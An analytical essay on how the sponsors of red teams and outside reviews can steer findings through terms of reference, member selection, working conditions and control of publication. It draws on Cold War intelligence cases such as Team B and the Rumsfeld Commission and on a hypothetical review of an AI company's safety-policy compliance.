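# How the sponsor of a red team can decide its conclusions: terms of reference, membership, deadlines and control of release

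## What a red team is, who sponsors it, and what capture means

A red team is a group whose job is to challenge an organisation's plans, assumptions or estimates. The name comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term's spread from there to intelligence work, computer security and artificial intelligence, where it now mostly means probing a model for harmful or incorrect outputs.

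Military planners use the term more widely. The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) describes independent challenge that helps an "end user" make a better-informed decision. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, gave the fullest classification in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It distinguished three types:

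- Surrogate adversaries play an enemy or competitor. They may be soldiers acting as the opposing force at a training centre, hackers attacking a network, or engineers inventing ways to defeat a weapon.
- Devil's advocates criticise a plan or an estimate and sometimes offer an alternative. The board's example was a 1998 commission on the ballistic missile threat, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, which worked from the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions.
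- Independent sources of judgment are advisory boards and similar groups, often of senior people, who act as a sounding board for whoever appointed them.

Cancian (2017) points out in *Red Team* that some writers use "red team" only for surrogate adversaries. The wider usage matters for AI companies because it covers very different jobs, such as a tester trying to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot and a panel judging the company's safety policy. The panel's opinion is easier for a sponsor to shape than the transcript a tester can show after succeeding.

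### The sponsor

The sponsor of a red team is the person or body that commissions the team and receives its report. The sponsor may be the organisation under review, its overseer, or a rival or opponent.

US missile defence has faced challenges from all three positions. The Missile Defense Agency and its predecessors ran their own red teams for almost two decades. Congress, which oversees the agency, created the 1998 commission by law. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the planned system, published a study of countermeasures in 2000. The Defense Science Board called such outside work "free red teaming".

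The three groups face different pressures. The agency's own team depends on the agency for money, data and its next assignment, so a finding that the system does not work offends the people who control all three. A congressional commission does not need the agency's goodwill, but it was created by lawmakers who may have their own views about how large the threat should look. An opponent's team answers to neither the agency nor the lawmakers, but it gets the least access, and its sponsors would have little use for a favourable report.

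The board thought the 1998 commission had perhaps affected the programme more than any other external red team. That judgment should be discounted somewhat, because Rumsfeld was Secretary of Defense when the board delivered it to his department. Like the red teams it was describing, the board was an adviser reviewing its own sponsor. Its chairman did criticise the department, calling its record with red teams "mixed at best". The board no longer exists in that form. The Department of War announced in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) that the Secretary was merging it with another advisory board, and a later release from the department gave the aim as "one voice for innovation" in place of "competing recommendations".

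### How red teams fail

The Defense Science Board listed five typical causes of red team failure. A team may not take its assignment seriously, or it may lose its independence. It may be so far from the decision that nobody listens. It may have so little contact with "blue" (the owners of the plan under challenge) that it becomes one more critic on the sidelines. Its members may leak findings and lose the confidence of the decision-makers. Teams that act as surrogate adversaries can also fail because they imagine an enemy who thinks as they do, or because they lack the people or money to test blue seriously.

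Capture is a loss of independence that makes a red team's findings follow the wishes of its sponsor or of the organisation it reviews. The board wrote that the bureaucracy could "capture" a team, and that a team could do this to itself by "trying to figure out what the sponsor really wants". Capture doesn't require a bribe or an instruction. Members of the board's task force recalled that, on red teams where they had served, they rarely received a clear statement of the objective. A team without a clear question has to guess at one, and the sponsor's known preferences are the easiest guide.

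Long immersion can have the same effect. In a book excerpt published with WBUR's *Succeeding By 'Thinking Like The Enemy'* (2015), the policy analyst Micah Zenko describes how employees adopt the preferences of their bosses and workplaces. His main example is the CIA's interrogation programme after September 11, 2001. The officers who had developed and managed the programme also assessed it, along with contractors who had a financial interest in its continuing, and both groups judged it highly effective. The only external analysis relied on two reviewers. One admitted to lacking the expertise for the job, and the other lacked the necessary information.

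That case shows both sides of what the board called the trade-off between independence and interaction. Contact with blue gives a red team the facts it needs for useful criticism, but it also brings friendships, shared assumptions and a sense of what is acceptable to say. Distance protects the team from these influences but limits its information. The missile defence agency ran one programme largely separate from blue, in which small groups of young officers and engineers, with no classified information about the US system, designed and often built devices to defeat it. Several of the devices flew in tests. The board could not tell whether the work had much effect on the agency's plans.

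The board's best example of managing the trade-off was a Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in US missile submarines since the early 1970s. Its team had access to the details of the submarine programme but answered to a senior official outside that programme's management, who judged the team's work and could order changes.

### The four controls

A sponsor may want a real challenge or what Cancian calls cover for a decision already made. Either way, the sponsor uses the same four controls, normally in this order: the question, the membership, the conduct of the work and the release of the findings.

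The sponsor first sets the question in the terms of reference, the written mandate that states what a review must answer, what it may not examine, and to whom it reports. The board advised sponsors to make the terms broad, but not so broad that the task becomes impossible, and to avoid biasing the team's thinking.

Next the sponsor picks the members, and expertise is only part of that choice. The board gave the example of an engineer who used to work two levels below the Chief Engineer, must now challenge that person, and expects to return to an even lower post. The best-known dispute over membership concerns Team B, the outside panel that reassessed Soviet strategic aims in 1976.

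While the team works, the sponsor controls its time, its access to people and documents, and its rules. In May 1942 the Japanese navy held a war game to test its plan for Midway. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. Someone asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, but the answer was vague and nobody pursued it. In the battle, enemy carriers did appear there, and Japan lost. A large US exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, drew similar complaints about its rules.

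The last way a sponsor can decide a red team's conclusions is by controlling their release. Bogdan Dzakovic spent seven years on a Federal Aviation Administration team that tested airport security with simulated attacks. In his testimony to the 9/11 Commission, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), he alleged that the team breached security up to 90% of the time and that the agency suppressed its warnings, in some cases by ordering the team not to write them up.

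The order of the controls matters because an early one can make the later ones unnecessary. A sponsor who keeps an awkward subject out of the terms of reference has no findings on it to suppress, and can safely appoint distinguished members and publish their full report.

### The opposite-finding test

Capture is hard to observe directly because it happens partly in people's heads. The arrangement around a review is easier to examine. Readers can assess most of it with the opposite-finding test, which is to ask whether the same arrangement could have produced and published the opposite conclusion.

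In a hypothetical case, an AI company has a safety policy that promises to test every new model before release for its ability to help build biological weapons. The company hires a firm to check whether it has kept the policy. The firm also sells the company other services, which bring in a third of the firm's revenue. The firm has three weeks to read documents that the company selects and interview staff with a company lawyer in the room. The company can decide whether to publish the result. The firm finds that the company complied, and the company announces this.

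Now suppose that the company had released one model without the test. The question put to the firm covers such a lapse, so the terms of reference allow the opposite finding. The choice of reviewer discourages that finding, because the firm could lose business by reporting it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, note that the wish to keep a large client can make reviews too favourable, especially at small firms, and that selling the client other services adds a conflict of interest. A reviewer also has a reason to be strict, since it needs to protect its reputation. The way the work is done makes the finding unlikely too, because a test that never took place leaves no results for the company to hand over, and an employee who knows about the gap would have to mention it in front of the lawyer. If the firm discovered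 the lapse anyway, the company could keep the report to itself, so the arrangement fails the test.

A different arrangement would pass: a firm with no other business from the company, free to choose its documents and to interview staff in private, under a contract that commits the company in advance to publishing the overall result. The finding might be the same, word for word. It would be worth more, and elementary probability shows why. Let *p* be a reader's initial estimate that the company complied, *a* the chance of a favourable finding if it did, and *b* the chance of a favourable finding if it did not. After a favourable finding, the reader's estimate should be

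*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With *p* at 70%, *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%, the estimate rises to about 91%. If the firm would have reported compliance whatever it found, *a* and *b* are both 100%, so the report provides no evidence about compliance and the estimate stays at 70%.

A veto over publication does a different kind of damage, because the sponsor can keep an unfavourable report from the public, and people who never knew of the review will not notice that the report is missing. A favourable report still keeps its value if the firm's work is sound and there was only one review.

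US intelligence agencies built something close to the opposite-finding test into their work in 2007, after Israeli officials brought evidence that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at Al Kibar. According to Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, the agencies commissioned two red teams with opposite goals. A private-sector analyst was to show that the building was a reactor, and a group of senior CIA analysts with the same data was to show that it was something else. The CIA group spent a week considering alternatives, including chemical weapons, missiles and a presidential vanity project, and the best it found was a fake reactor. Either mandate alone would fail the test, but the two together passed because each answer had someone working to support it and the same officials received both.

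The test resembles an idea from psychology. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that people would judge with less bias if induced to consider possibilities at odds with their beliefs, and they ran two experiments on the idea. Their remedy works on an individual's thinking, so even an open-minded reviewer can still be bound by a bad contract.

### What capture is not

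An honest reviewer can be wrong. Homewood and colleagues say that a reviewer may pass a company that broke its policy or fail one that kept it, and that poor information or thin expertise can be enough to cause either mistake. Capture pushes errors towards the answer that the sponsor or the reviewed organisation prefers. Readers can seldom tell from a single report whether an error was honest or due to capture, which is one reason to examine how the review was set up.

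A narrow scope is not capture either, provided that the reviewers state it. Homewood and colleagues separate a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety policy, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the policy and its implementation are enough to control the danger. A company can comply fully with a weak policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that reviewers list whatever they excluded and give the reason, including any refusal of access. It also warns that narrow scopes can let organisations meet their commitments in form but not in substance. A narrow review becomes a problem when the company advertises its result as a general finding of safety.

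A red team can also keep its independence and produce a sound report that nobody uses. This happened at US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, where Alexandra Gerber served on the red team in 2012 and 2013. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) recalls that the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team disputed both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the point, but they had no clear process for turning it into a contingency plan and no duty to show it to the decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

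An ignored report can be hard to tell from a suppressed one. Cancian presents the aviation agency's case as a failure to act on bad news, whereas Dzakovic alleges that officials stopped the team from recording it.

Capture can favour alarm as well as reassurance. A company that wants to release a product has reason to prefer a reassuring review, while a competitor that wants to delay the release, or an agency whose budget grows with the threat, has reason to prefer an alarming one. A finding fixed in advance may still be true. In 2007 the private-sector analyst had orders to argue that the building at Al Kibar was a reactor, and the officials who weighed that argument against the CIA group's work concluded that it was. Evidence that a sponsor fixed a conclusion in advance is a reason to look for other support for it, but not a reason to assume it is false.

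## How the terms of reference shape the findings

A sponsor writes the terms of reference before the red team starts work, and often before anyone has joined it. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, led a panel that examined a disputed intelligence estimate on missile threats. The panel's report, *Missile Threats* (1996), told senior intelligence officials that it was their job to stop the wording of a request from predetermining the answer. The wording can do this even when the red team is honest, every sentence in its report is true, and the sponsor publishes all of it.

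### How wording steers a review

A leading question shows the team which answer the sponsor prefers. If the sponsor asks whether members agree that a plan meets its goals, a team that disagrees must begin by contradicting the sponsor. A question can also presuppose an answer. Asking how to improve the plan assumes that the organisation should keep it, so members who think it should be dropped cannot say so within the question they were given.

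Sponsors can also choose whether to ask what could happen or what is likely. A team can show that something could happen with one plausible story. To say how likely it is, the team has to weigh that story against all the others. Military planners need to know about improbable disasters, but someone dividing a budget among several dangers needs probabilities, which a list of possible events doesn't provide.

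The terms of reference can also set the burden of proof, which is easier to overlook. Suppose that, on the available evidence, a system has a 40% chance of being unsafe. A team told to report a danger only if it is at least 90% sure of one will write that it found no adequate evidence of danger. A team told to certify the system only if it is at least 90% sure that the system is safe will write that nobody has shown it to be safe. The two teams agree about the evidence, and their findings would be the same at any probability of danger between 10% and 90%.

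The most direct way for a sponsor to shape the findings is to exclude a subject from the terms of reference. In February 2004 President George W. Bush created a commission on US intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, chaired by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. beSpacific's *President Announces Members of WMD Commission* reports that he used an executive order and named members himself. In March 2005 the commission reported that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It also stated that it had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence they received.

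The commissioners asked whether officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, and found no evidence of it. But much of the public argument was about whether the president and his colleagues had described the intelligence fairly when they made the case for war, and the commission could neither clear nor blame them on that question. Its mandate therefore fails the opposite-finding test on this subject, however independent its members were. The Senate Intelligence Committee answered that question in June 2008, when it reported that available intelligence had generally supported the administration's statements about Iraqi weapons, though the statements often left out the analysts' doubts. The committee also found that the intelligence had not supported the suggestion of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

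### A truthful test that favours its sponsor

A sponsor can gain from designing a review even if the team reports honestly, the sponsor publishes every result, and readers know exactly how the review works. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The same arithmetic applies directly to the review of a plan.

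In a simple example, a department needs a board's approval for its plans. Both initially give any plan a 30% chance of being sound, and the board approves a plan only if that chance reaches 50%. The department can choose the test but cannot hide or alter the result. Without a test, the board rejects every plan. With a perfect test, it approves the 30% of plans that are sound.

The department does best with a test that passes every sound plan and also passes 3/7 of the unsound ones. Out of 100 plans, 30 are sound and all of them pass. Of the 70 unsound plans, 30 pass and 40 fail. When the board sees a pass, the chance that the plan is sound is therefore

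0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%,

which is just enough for approval. The board approves 60 plans in 100 while knowing that only 30 are sound.

The board knows that some of the plans it approves are bad, but each approval is reasonable given what the test can reveal. The department loses nothing from the 40 failures, since the board would have rejected those plans anyway, and the failures make a pass credible. The board gains very little from the arrangement. It makes the right decision on 70 plans, by rejecting 40 bad ones and approving 30 good ones, but it would have been right just as often if it had rejected all 100 without any review.

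A more demanding board limits the damage. If *p* is the starting chance that a plan is sound and *t* is the higher level that the board requires, the most lenient test that still persuades the board passes a fraction

*b* = *p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*)

of unsound plans, and the board approves a share *p*/*t* of all plans. With *t* at 75%, the department can pass only one unsound plan in seven, and its approval rate falls to 40%. With *t* at 90% the rate is about 33%, not far above the 30% that a perfect test would give.

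The model makes strong assumptions about the board, which must share the department's starting estimate, know the test's error rates, apply probability theory correctly and approve when the odds are exactly even. The department must also control all the evidence, so that no unexpected witness turns up and the board cannot order a test of its own. Persuasion can also fail because of a small mistake about the reader. Robertson extended the example to judges who dislike losses more than they value gains, and found that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates that dislike. Similarly, in the plan review, a test tuned to bring the board to exactly 50% wins no approvals if the board requires 55%.

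Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that, if the reader is rational, a sponsor who cannot commit to reporting the result truthfully gains no more than the sponsor in their model. But a less careful board that mistook the lenient test for a perfect one would approve every plan that passed, so the department could get every plan approved by passing them all.

Terms of reference can have a roughly similar effect, though no real sponsor sets out to pass three-sevenths of bad plans. For instance, if they limit a team to threats on an agreed list, sound plans will pass, but so will some unsound plans whose weaknesses lie elsewhere. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of tobacco companies that commission outside studies of smoking and health. The companies may find it hard to suppress or distort the results, but they can limit in advance how precise the studies will be.

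### Searching in one direction

A mandate to look for the worst case produces a different kind of error, and its size is easy to calculate in an idealised example. Suppose the evidence on some quantity allows *k* equally defensible readings. Each is right on average, but each contains an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. A team that picked a reading at random would have no bias. A team with orders to report the most alarming one reports the largest of the *k* errors, and in standard deviations the average of that largest error is

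∫ *x* · *k* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the normal density, Φ is the cumulative probability and the integral runs over all values of *x*. The result is 0.85 for three readings, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

Suppose a country will actually need ten years to build a long-range missile, and each estimate drawn from the evidence has a standard error of two years. A team that must report the earliest of five defensible estimates will say, on average, that the country needs about seven years and eight months, even though nobody on the team has made anything up.

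A larger or more diligent team makes the bias worse, because it finds more readings to choose from. The bias is smaller when the readings share some of their errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the bias for five readings drops from 1.16 to about 0.82 standard deviations. A team told to find the most reassuring reading will be biased by the same amount in the other direction. A sponsor who commissions both searches, as US intelligence did over the Syrian reactor, can at least see how far apart the defensible readings are, and if the errors are symmetric, the midpoint between the two extremes has no bias. A reader who sees only one of the reports needs to know which extreme the team was looking for and roughly how many readings it considered, but reports seldom give the number.

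### Three reviews of one missile estimate

Between 1996 and 1998, three groups examined National Intelligence Estimate 95-19 of November 1995, *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years*, and reached three different conclusions. National Intelligence Estimates are the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative forecasts. This one stated that within 15 years no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states.

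The forecast came out during a dispute over whether to build a national missile defence. Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's public hearing *Intelligence Analysis on the Long-Range Missile Threat to the United States* (1996), said that some in the Clinton administration had used the estimate to defer a defensive system. Other members of Congress alleged that policymakers had influenced the analysts.

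The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published its review as *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996). The Gates panel reported four months later. The third review came from the commission under Donald Rumsfeld, whose *Executive Summary* (1998) sets out its mandate and reasoning.

| | GAO, August 1996 | Gates panel, December 1996 | Rumsfeld Commission, July 1998 |
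|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Floyd Spence, Republican chairman of the House Committee on National Security | Congress, which told the Director of Central Intelligence to arrange the review | Congress, by law |
| Question | Was the estimate objective and supported by facts, and how did it compare with two estimates from 1993? | Were the estimate's assumptions and conclusions sound? | What are the "nature and magnitude" of the existing and emerging ballistic missile threat? |
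| Reviewers | GAO staff, helped by an outside missile expert | Gates, at the Director's request, and six other outsiders | Nine members: congressional leaders nominated them and the Director appointed them |
| Finding | The estimate overstated its certainty and left its main assumptions unstated | No political interference; a new long-range missile threat was unlikely before 2010 | North Korea and Iran could threaten the US within about five years of deciding to, perhaps with little or no warning |

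GAO drew up five standards for a good estimate from the published views of intelligence officials and commissions, and checked the missile estimate against them. It did not try to judge the missile threat itself. The estimate acknowledged dissenting views and gaps in the intelligence, as the standards required. But it seldom put numbers on its confidence, did not identify its critical assumptions and did not explore unlikely events that would overturn its conclusions. One unstated assumption was that no country with intercontinental missiles would sell them, and GAO found a single paragraph supporting it.

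The Gates panel's findings are compatible with GAO's, because an estimate can be badly argued and still correct. GAO judged the published reasoning and had little else to go on, because the intelligence agencies refused to let it interview officials or see supporting documents. The panel had seen the background material and also judged the conclusion. Its members thought the analysts had a stronger case than they had put on paper, and wanted them to state more categorically that any country building such a missile would have to flight-test it.

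The panel also traced some of the estimate's problems to its scope. The military's missile defence organisation had asked about foreign missile threats to the United States. Space Command had asked about ballistic and cruise missiles, and about threats to allies and to forces abroad. After several changes of title, the analysts themselves narrowed the question to North America. They gave cruise missiles little attention and did not properly consider Alaska and Hawaii, an omission the panel called "foolish from every possible perspective".

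Congress gave the Rumsfeld Commission a neutral question, and the commissioners decided how to interpret it. PBS quotes the physicists Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, who objected that the commission had assessed which threats were possible without assessing which were likely. Its main finding was that a country could build the missile within five years of deciding to do so. The commissioners added that the United States might not know of that decision for several years.

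### What happened to the missiles

On August 31, 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1. It failed to put its small satellite into orbit, but the launch made the commission look prescient. In *Rumsfeld Reprise*, a critical article from 2003, the retired State Department intelligence official Thielmann says the agencies then changed their methods. In their 1999 estimate, they began to count a missile as a threat from its first flight test instead of waiting until it was ready for use, and they gave more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was likely. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, Senator Jesse Helms praised a later estimate for lacking the "criminally misleading caveats" of earlier ones.

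The missiles came much more slowly. Thielmann noted that by the summer of 2003 none of the emerging missile states had flown a missile 3,000 kilometres, while an intercontinental missile has a range of at least 5,500. North Korea first tested the larger Taepo Dong-2 in July 2006, and it failed within a minute. The country put a satellite into orbit in December 2012 and first tested an intercontinental missile successfully in July 2017, nineteen years after the commission's report.

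The forecast in the 1995 estimate therefore held for its full 15 years, and so did the Gates panel's. GAO's criticism still holds, because one correct forecast does not show that the analysts were right to be completely certain. The commission's forecast is harder to judge, because five years was about right if North Korea made its decision in 2012 but badly wrong if it decided in 1995. Thielmann concluded that the commissioners had misjudged these states' intentions, their speed, or both. He also pointed to their statement that North Korea and Iran were "even now" pursuing the means to threaten US territory, which gave readers the impression that the five years had already begun.

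### How much the question explains

The three reviews addressed different questions, which explains nearly all of the apparent conflict between GAO and the other two, and much of the conflict between Gates and Rumsfeld. A country may be able to build a missile within five years of deciding to, yet still be unlikely to have one by 2010, because it decides late, runs short of money or gives up. The Gates panel recognized this difference. It found the analysts' case persuasive, but complained that they had never asked what would happen if an adversary took an unexpected route, and it called for a red team to look for ways a threat could arrive before 2010. The Rumsfeld Commission did much of that work.

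The two groups also disagreed about facts, and rewording the mandate would not have settled those disagreements. The Gates panel reasoned from earlier programmes, in which China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its intercontinental missiles and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher. The Rumsfeld Commission argued that newer programmes did not follow this pattern, since the countries running them could get extensive foreign help and would accept missiles that were less accurate, reliable and safe. The panel expected intelligence agencies to report any important development promptly, whereas the commission expected some countries to conceal it.

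Membership may have mattered too. *What we did* (Garwin, 1998) records that Republican leaders nominated six of the nine commissioners and Democratic leaders three. Richard Garwin, a critic of missile defence, was one of the three Democratic nominees. In the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, the former Pentagon official Lawrence Korb described the commission as a Republican effort to reassess a threat that the CIA had made look too distant, and placed it in a line of such efforts going back to Team B in 1976. The commission's unanimity and part of the timetable count against a purely partisan explanation. Congress created the commission in the defence authorization law for fiscal 1997, before the Gates panel reported, although Thielmann presents it as a fresh attempt after that panel had failed to deliver a more alarming view. The appointments came after the panel reported,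 however, so the leaders who nominated the members could have known its findings.

The commission also had far better access than GAO. An attachment to its report, *Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, records meetings with more than 300 intelligence staff and sessions on foreign missile threats with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, two large defence contractors. The three reviews differed in too many ways for anyone to quantify how much the question affected the findings.

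### An experiment on agendas

Laboratory work can hold more of these things constant. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine asked groups of students to choose one of five options by majority vote. They paid each student according to the option the group chose, which let them set the students' preferences in advance. Each group followed a fixed agenda that divided the options step by step. A group might vote on whether to keep A and B or C, D and E, and then vote again within the set it had kept. Plott and Levine designed each agenda to lead to a particular option, and most groups chose the option predicted. The two men had already tried the method on their own flying club, whose members followed their agenda and chose the fleet of aircraft that Plott and Levine favoured.

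The experiment shows that whoever divides up a decision can influence its result without changing what anyone wants. It is weaker evidence about red teams, which mostly report on facts and, unlike the students, can object to their instructions. The closest parallel is a review done in stages. If a sponsor first asks a team to choose between two versions of a programme and only then asks how to run the winner, the team never votes on whether to end the programme.

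### When a narrow mandate is justified

There can be good reasons to restrict a review, as the Rumsfeld Commission shows. Its members disagreed about missile defence both before and after the review. Rumsfeld made clear that they would assess the threat and leave the response to others, and The Washington Times (2004) reported that this won over critics of missile defence such as Garwin. The restriction also saved time. Congress allowed six months from the first meeting, and the commission met the deadline with a 307-page classified report. The managers of the 1995 estimate, by contrast, lost months to delays and slow work on the terms of reference, and the analysts then had to finish the draft in a hurry.

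Legal authority is another reason to keep the terms of reference narrow. The CIA refused to cooperate with GAO, arguing that Congress had given oversight of intelligence to other bodies, while the law that created the commission called on the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence to cooperate fully. A reviewer who stays within an undisputed mandate may learn more than one who claims a wider subject but cannot get the documents.

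However, the commission's silence on policy did not stop supporters of missile defence from using its report to argue for deployment. Garwin insisted that readers must treat the report as neutral, because the commissioners had not considered whether deploying the planned system was wise. Thielmann credits the report and the North Korean launch together with giving the programme a huge push. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Hugh Shelton, doubted nearly all of the report's main points and saw no need to speed up the programme. The Defense Science Board later praised the commission for helping officials accept red team analyses that went beyond cautious extrapolation from known weapons. The board's chairman at the time, William Schneider, had been one of the nine commissioners.

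A narrow mandate is easiest to defend when the answer does not depend on the excluded subject, or when someone else has the authority and time to examine it. The reviewers should also be free to say that an exclusion matters. The Rumsfeld Commission did this with cruise missiles, which the Gates panel had thought the 1995 estimate neglected. The commission explained that a detailed study would exceed its charter, and warned that such missiles could become more attractive to the countries it was examining. A check on whether an AI company has followed its own safety policy can be useful under the same conditions.

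The Silberman-Robb commission also disclosed its exclusion, and the Senate committee eventually covered the missing subject by comparing official statements with the intelligence. But the committee published that comparison more than four years after Bush set up the commission, when he had already won re-election and was in his last year in office.

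## How the choice of members shapes the findings: Team B, 1976

A sponsor can influence a red team's findings even when the question is neutral, because it usually chooses the members too. When experts disagree, the sponsor can get the findings it prefers without pressuring anyone, by inviting experts who already hold that view and letting them report honestly.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that the experts in a field are evenly split between two views, and that a sponsor draws a panel of seven from them at random. Each view then has a 50% chance of a majority. Now suppose that the sponsor draws the seven from a narrower pool, such as people whom a like-minded official recommends, and that a share *p* of this pool holds the first view. The chance that at least four of the seven hold it is

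Σ C(7, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(7 − *k*),

where the sum runs over *k* = 4, 5, 6 and 7, and C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of seven. The chance is 80% when *p* is 65%, and 97% when *p* is 80%.

Enlarging the panel makes the imbalance worse. If fifteen members are drawn at random from the pool in which 65% hold the first view, the chance of a majority for that view rises to 89%.

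A sponsor who cannot control the whole pool can get much the same result with a few appointments. If two of the seven members are known to share the sponsor's view, and the other five are chosen at random from the evenly split field, only two of those five need to agree for a majority. The chance that at least two will is 26/32, or 81%. With three members known to share the sponsor's view, the chance of a majority is 15/16, or 94%.

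Unanimity is also less impressive when most of the pool already holds the same view. A panel of seven drawn at random from an evenly split field will unanimously hold the first view one time in 128, compared with about one time in five if 80% of the pool holds it. The Rumsfeld Commission's unanimity was persuasive because its members were known to disagree about missile defence.

These figures assume that members vote independently and keep the views they arrived with. Good evidence may change some members' minds, which would weaken the effect of selection. But discussion among like-minded members can strengthen it. Psychologists have found in many experiments that such groups tend to end up with more extreme views than their members started with.

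### How the CIA came to invite its critics

In the 1970s the US intelligence agencies wrote an annual National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was a group of prominent outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller and the future Secretary of State George Shultz. In August 1975 it complained to President Gerald Ford that the 1974 estimate was "projecting a sense of complacency unsupported by the facts", and proposed that an independent group write a competing assessment. That morning, before the board complained, the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had told Ford that it was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", although the estimates could be better. His remark appears in the notes to the State Department's document collection *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

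William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused. The heads of the intelligence agencies unanimously supported his letter to Ford, which forms part of *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process* (Colby, 1975). Colby found it hard to see how a temporary group could do a more thorough job than the agencies. Such a group could certainly produce sharply drawn scenarios of what the Soviet Union might do, but he thought intelligence officers also had a duty to say which dangers were unlikely. He suggested that the board read the new 1975 estimate before anyone went further.

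The board read it, found weaknesses, and asked again in April 1976. By then Ford had replaced Colby with George H. W. Bush, who agreed. The board's chairman, Leo Cherne, set out twelve ground rules for the experiment in a letter to Bush, *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. The CIA had written the letter itself. Bush's deputy George Carver sent the board a draft to sign after he asked Bush for permission and Bush replied, "Let her fly!! OK."

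Under the rules, the agencies' analysts, now called the A Team, would write the 1976 estimate as usual. Bush would choose three issues and, in consultation with a committee of the board, a B Team for each. The B Teams would work separately, with the same information and deadline as the A Team. The two sides would then exchange drafts, meet to defend them, revise them if they wished, and write comments on each other's work. The heads of the agencies would study all the papers and comments. Bush would issue the official estimate, and a separate volume would contain the B Teams' papers, the A Team's analysis of the same subjects and both sides' comments. A panel of senior officials who used the estimates would then review the experiment.

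These rules were even-handed in most respects. Each side had to answer the other, and neither could delete what the other had written. Cherne described the aim as finding "possible alternative" explanations of the evidence, which could in principle have been less threatening than the official one. But members only had to have expertise and a security clearance, and to have played no part in writing the estimate. The rules did not require a B Team to include people who disagreed with one another. US law already required most federal advisory committees to be balanced, but it exempted the CIA's.

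The subjects had also changed. The 1975 proposal covered two technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the Soviet ability to find submarines. The three B Teams of 1976 studied missile accuracy, low-altitude air defence and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the team that studied strategic objectives.

### The mandate and the members

The team described its own task more narrowly than the ground rules did. According to the introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), its members were to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates indicated. If so, they were to explain why the estimates had gone wrong. Under this mandate the team could have reported that no such case existed, but it had no reason to ask whether the estimates were already too alarming.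 The mandate therefore fails the opposite-finding test regardless of who the members were.

Team B acknowledged in its introduction that Bush's staff and the board had wanted analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. It added that its members had tried to look at the evidence objectively.

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the team. His four associates were William Van Cleave, a professor; Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation; John Vogt, a retired Air Force general; and Daniel Graham, a retired Army general who had recently headed the Defense Intelligence Agency. An advisory panel had five more members: the former ambassadors Foy Kohler and Seymour Weiss, the former Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze, the Air Force general Jasper Welch, and Paul Wolfowitz of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Welch and Wolfowitz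 still worked for the government, so not everyone on the team was an outsider. If specialists on the Soviet Union had been evenly divided, ten chosen at random would all have held the more sombre view about one time in a thousand.

Accounts differ on who chose the members of Team B. The Senate committee that later investigated wrote that members of the advisory board "took an active role" in selecting all three B Teams. In *Team B*, an article for Commentary, Pipes (1986) insisted that he had picked his team himself, with Bush's approval, and had not met anyone from the board before he joined. The minutes partly support him, because they show him hoping to recruit Nitze after the work had begun. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because a sponsor who appoints a leader with known views and lets him recruit can shape the team without picking the other members.

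### Twelve weeks of work

Team B first met on August 18, 1976. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), a set of minutes and related papers, records that Pipes told his colleagues their mandate had no fixed definition, "and perhaps that's just as well". They agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". At the second meeting, Pipes said that if the team reached a different view of the Soviet threat, it should make "as strong a case as possible" for that view.

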